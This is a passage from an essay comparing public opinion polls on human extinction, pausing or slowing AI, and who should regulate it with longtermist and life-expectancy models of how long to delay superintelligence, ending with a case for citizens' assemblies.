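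But the same participants didn't reason like total utilitarians. They cared about average as well as total welfare, and some of their answers were odd. Caviola and his co-authors report that participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the population with higher total welfare grew stronger.

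David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper, called it a strong start but wanted further studies before anyone drew confident conclusions about the public's intuitions. Even if the finding holds, people can think that a happy new life is good without thinking that it is as good as saving an existing one. The threshold of 3 in a trillion for the 50-year delay is based on the assumption that the two are equally good.

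### How high a priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). About two-thirds in each country said extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. Americans' strongest reasons included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

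How much people say they would give up to prevent extinction depends on how they are asked. In July 2022, 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median answer was that the world should spend 11 percent of its income on this, far above Ord's suggestion of about 1 percent. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues in March 2024, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. They also disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue.

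The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5 percent among Americans and 15 percent in a sample of 143 people in China. Participants were also asked how high the chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become society's top priority. The median answer was 30 percent among Americans and 40 percent in the Chinese sample.

These answers conflict sharply with the astronomical view, on which a 5 percent risk would be more than enough. They also fit poorly with counting only existing lives, because a 5 percent chance of losing everyone alive today is an expected loss of 410 million people, far more than homelessness kills. Some participants may have doubted that society could do much about the risk, although 67 percent of those in another of the studies thought it could make a meaningful difference. It seems more likely that most people don't set priorities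 by multiplying probabilities by deaths.

In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, and told them to use it in their answers. The training had no effect on how highly people ranked extinction against problems such as health care and education, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, participants first considered a danger to a city of one million people. This lowered the risk at which they said extinction should come first from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but again did not change their priorities.

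So the conflict probably doesn't come only from people failing to do the arithmetic. But the training was short, and people may need longer to change their minds about something this unfamiliar.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping AI

On AI, the public and longtermists sound much more alike. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. AP-NORC conducted the poll by interviewing 2,140 people from a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes it one of the more reliable polls on the subject.

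Other pollsters have asked what should be done. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey from the summer of 2025 that asked about such a pause. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked about a pause until AI is proven safe, but the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also comes from a policy group, and its respondents were volunteers from online panels. Politico commissioned a poll in September 2026, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, offered people four possible speeds.

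| Poll of Americans | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 1,509 adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe? | 64% for |
| Blaze Media on Politico's poll, 2,064 adults | Pause AI to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
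| Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Which of four speeds should AI companies choose? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
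| The same voters | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

Across the two forced-choice questions, support for the same ban drops by two-thirds when voters can choose safety standards instead. An activist could cite the first result as a mandate for prohibition, and a company could cite the second as a rejection of it. Together, the results suggest that most voters want binding rules and would accept a ban if they could not have those rules.

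Similarly, support for a pause was lower in Politico's poll, where the alternative was to continue for "significant benefits", than in Verasight's, which mentioned no benefits. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, so the wording may explain only part of the difference. People also tend to agree with the statement in agree-or-disagree questions, such as the last one in the table, because these questions don't mention what they would have to give up.

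Even with these reservations, few Americans want companies to go as fast as they can. The Future of Life Institute put the figure at 5 percent. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach over moving fast and staying ahead of countries like China. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

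Many of these people have reasons that longtermists would regard as secondary. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent more about AI agents acting by themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A longtermist and an office worker worried about losing their job can support the same safety law, but they might disagree about a perfectly safe AI system that took everyone's job.

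### Outside the United States

Politico's poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, says that 45 to 51 percent of people across the six countries supported a pause, while 31 to 40 percent supported carrying on. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if it meant developing AI more safely.

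Those six countries contain only about 8 percent of the world's population. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. This doesn't contradict the Western polls, because someone can like today's AI and still want superintelligence to wait. But it does mean that the Western polls can't be taken as the opinion of humanity.

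### Cures and the price of waiting

Bostrom's model includes the deaths a delay would cause, but most poll questions don't mention them. Politico's "significant benefits" could mean anything from a better search engine to a cure for cancer. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that most Americans expected AI to help medical innovation, but Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found them divided by March 2026 about its effect on health care. These answers don't show what risk people would accept for a cure, or how long they would wait for one if their own lives depended on it.

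The difference between age groups is the best available hint, and it fits the model poorly. Under the model, old people should be the most eager to launch because they have the fewest years left to live. But the AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Fifty percent of the younger group preferred compulsory federal review to a voluntary process, compared with 65 percent of all voters.

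This doesn't prove that old people misjudge their interests. They may doubt that AI will cure ageing, or care more about their grandchildren than about another thousand years of life. The pattern can also change. Gallup found that young adults in particular became more sceptical of AI in 2026. A national sample includes few people like the woman with a fatal illness, so a majority for a pause is weak evidence of what dying patients want.

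### Three answers to how long to wait

To compare preferences with the two models, suppose, as Bostrom often does, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. On the astronomical view, if the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than that, which it does until the risk falls to about one in 100 million. The wait is much shorter if humanity faces other dangers that a safe superintelligence would end. The last column uses a 0.1 percent chance each year that these dangers destroy humanity.

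| Risk if launched today | Best wait by life expectancy | Best wait on the astronomical view | The same, with other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 150 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | About 160 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 170 years | 38 years |

The polls can't be added to the table as a fourth column, because people gave conditions instead of dates. If the risk is 50 percent, we should wait under all three standards. If it is 5 percent, we should launch immediately under the life-expectancy model. Most people would probably disagree, since 82 percent of voters want companies to show first that they can control such a system, and a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is hardly under control. In this case, what people say they want is closer to longtermist advice than to what is in their interest according to the model.

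Living people's agreement with longtermists probably weakens after a decade or two of delay. By then, the risk in the 5 percent case would be below 1 percent, which many people might consider safe enough, or at least no worse than other dangers they live with. Anyone who accepts the longest waits in the table would still want well over a century more, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety could also mean waiting that long. But more Americans chose slowing down than stopping, and most gave up the ban when offered safety standards instead, so their answers are weak evidence that they would accept a delay longer than their lives.

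### Who people want in charge

Most Americans want someone to restrain AI companies, but they disagree about who should do it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In an AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24.

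They have little faith in politicians either. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. The Fox News poll also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

This distrust counts against both a company that launches on its own judgement and a longtermist official who wants emergency powers to stop it. A voter who supports a two-year pause because she fears the companies may oppose a fifty-year one because she fears whoever would enforce it.

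### What citizens' assemblies could add

Cremer and Kemp point out that the results of Schubert's and Caviola's studies depend on context, and they want deliberation as well as more surveys. One form of deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it over several meetings and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended making abortion widely available, which gave politicians a detailed proposal on a subject they had avoided for decades. The public made the final decision in a referendum the following year, when 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

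An assembly on AI could ask the questions that polls leave out. Members could hear from a dying patient and from an engineer who thinks the next system might kill everyone. They could then say whether they would accept a ten-year delay to lower that risk by one percentage point, and whether their answer would change if medical AI were exempt. They could explain what evidence of safety they would need before ending a pause.

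Nobody knows which way such discussions would shift people's views. Reflection strengthened the preference for higher total welfare in Caviola's experiments, and a reminder of the long term made more people find extinction uniquely bad. Coleman's training did not lead people to rank extinction higher among their priorities. Members might well come to value humanity's future more and still refuse to put it ahead of health care.

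The organisers could also steer the result. In the British experiment, a few sentences about a wonderful future raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad from 23 percent to 77 percent. An assembly that heard only about settling the galaxy might reach the opposite conclusion from one that heard only about cures, so people who disagree about AI should write the briefing together.

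Choosing members by lottery matters for a similar reason. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, surveyed beforehand, put the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. The average among 1,321 AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 16.2 percent. Differences in the questions and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried, and an assembly of volunteers would have the same problem.

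Even a well-run assembly could represent only the country that chose its members. An American assembly might accept a 5 percent risk in return for cures, but it would have no authority to do so on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan.
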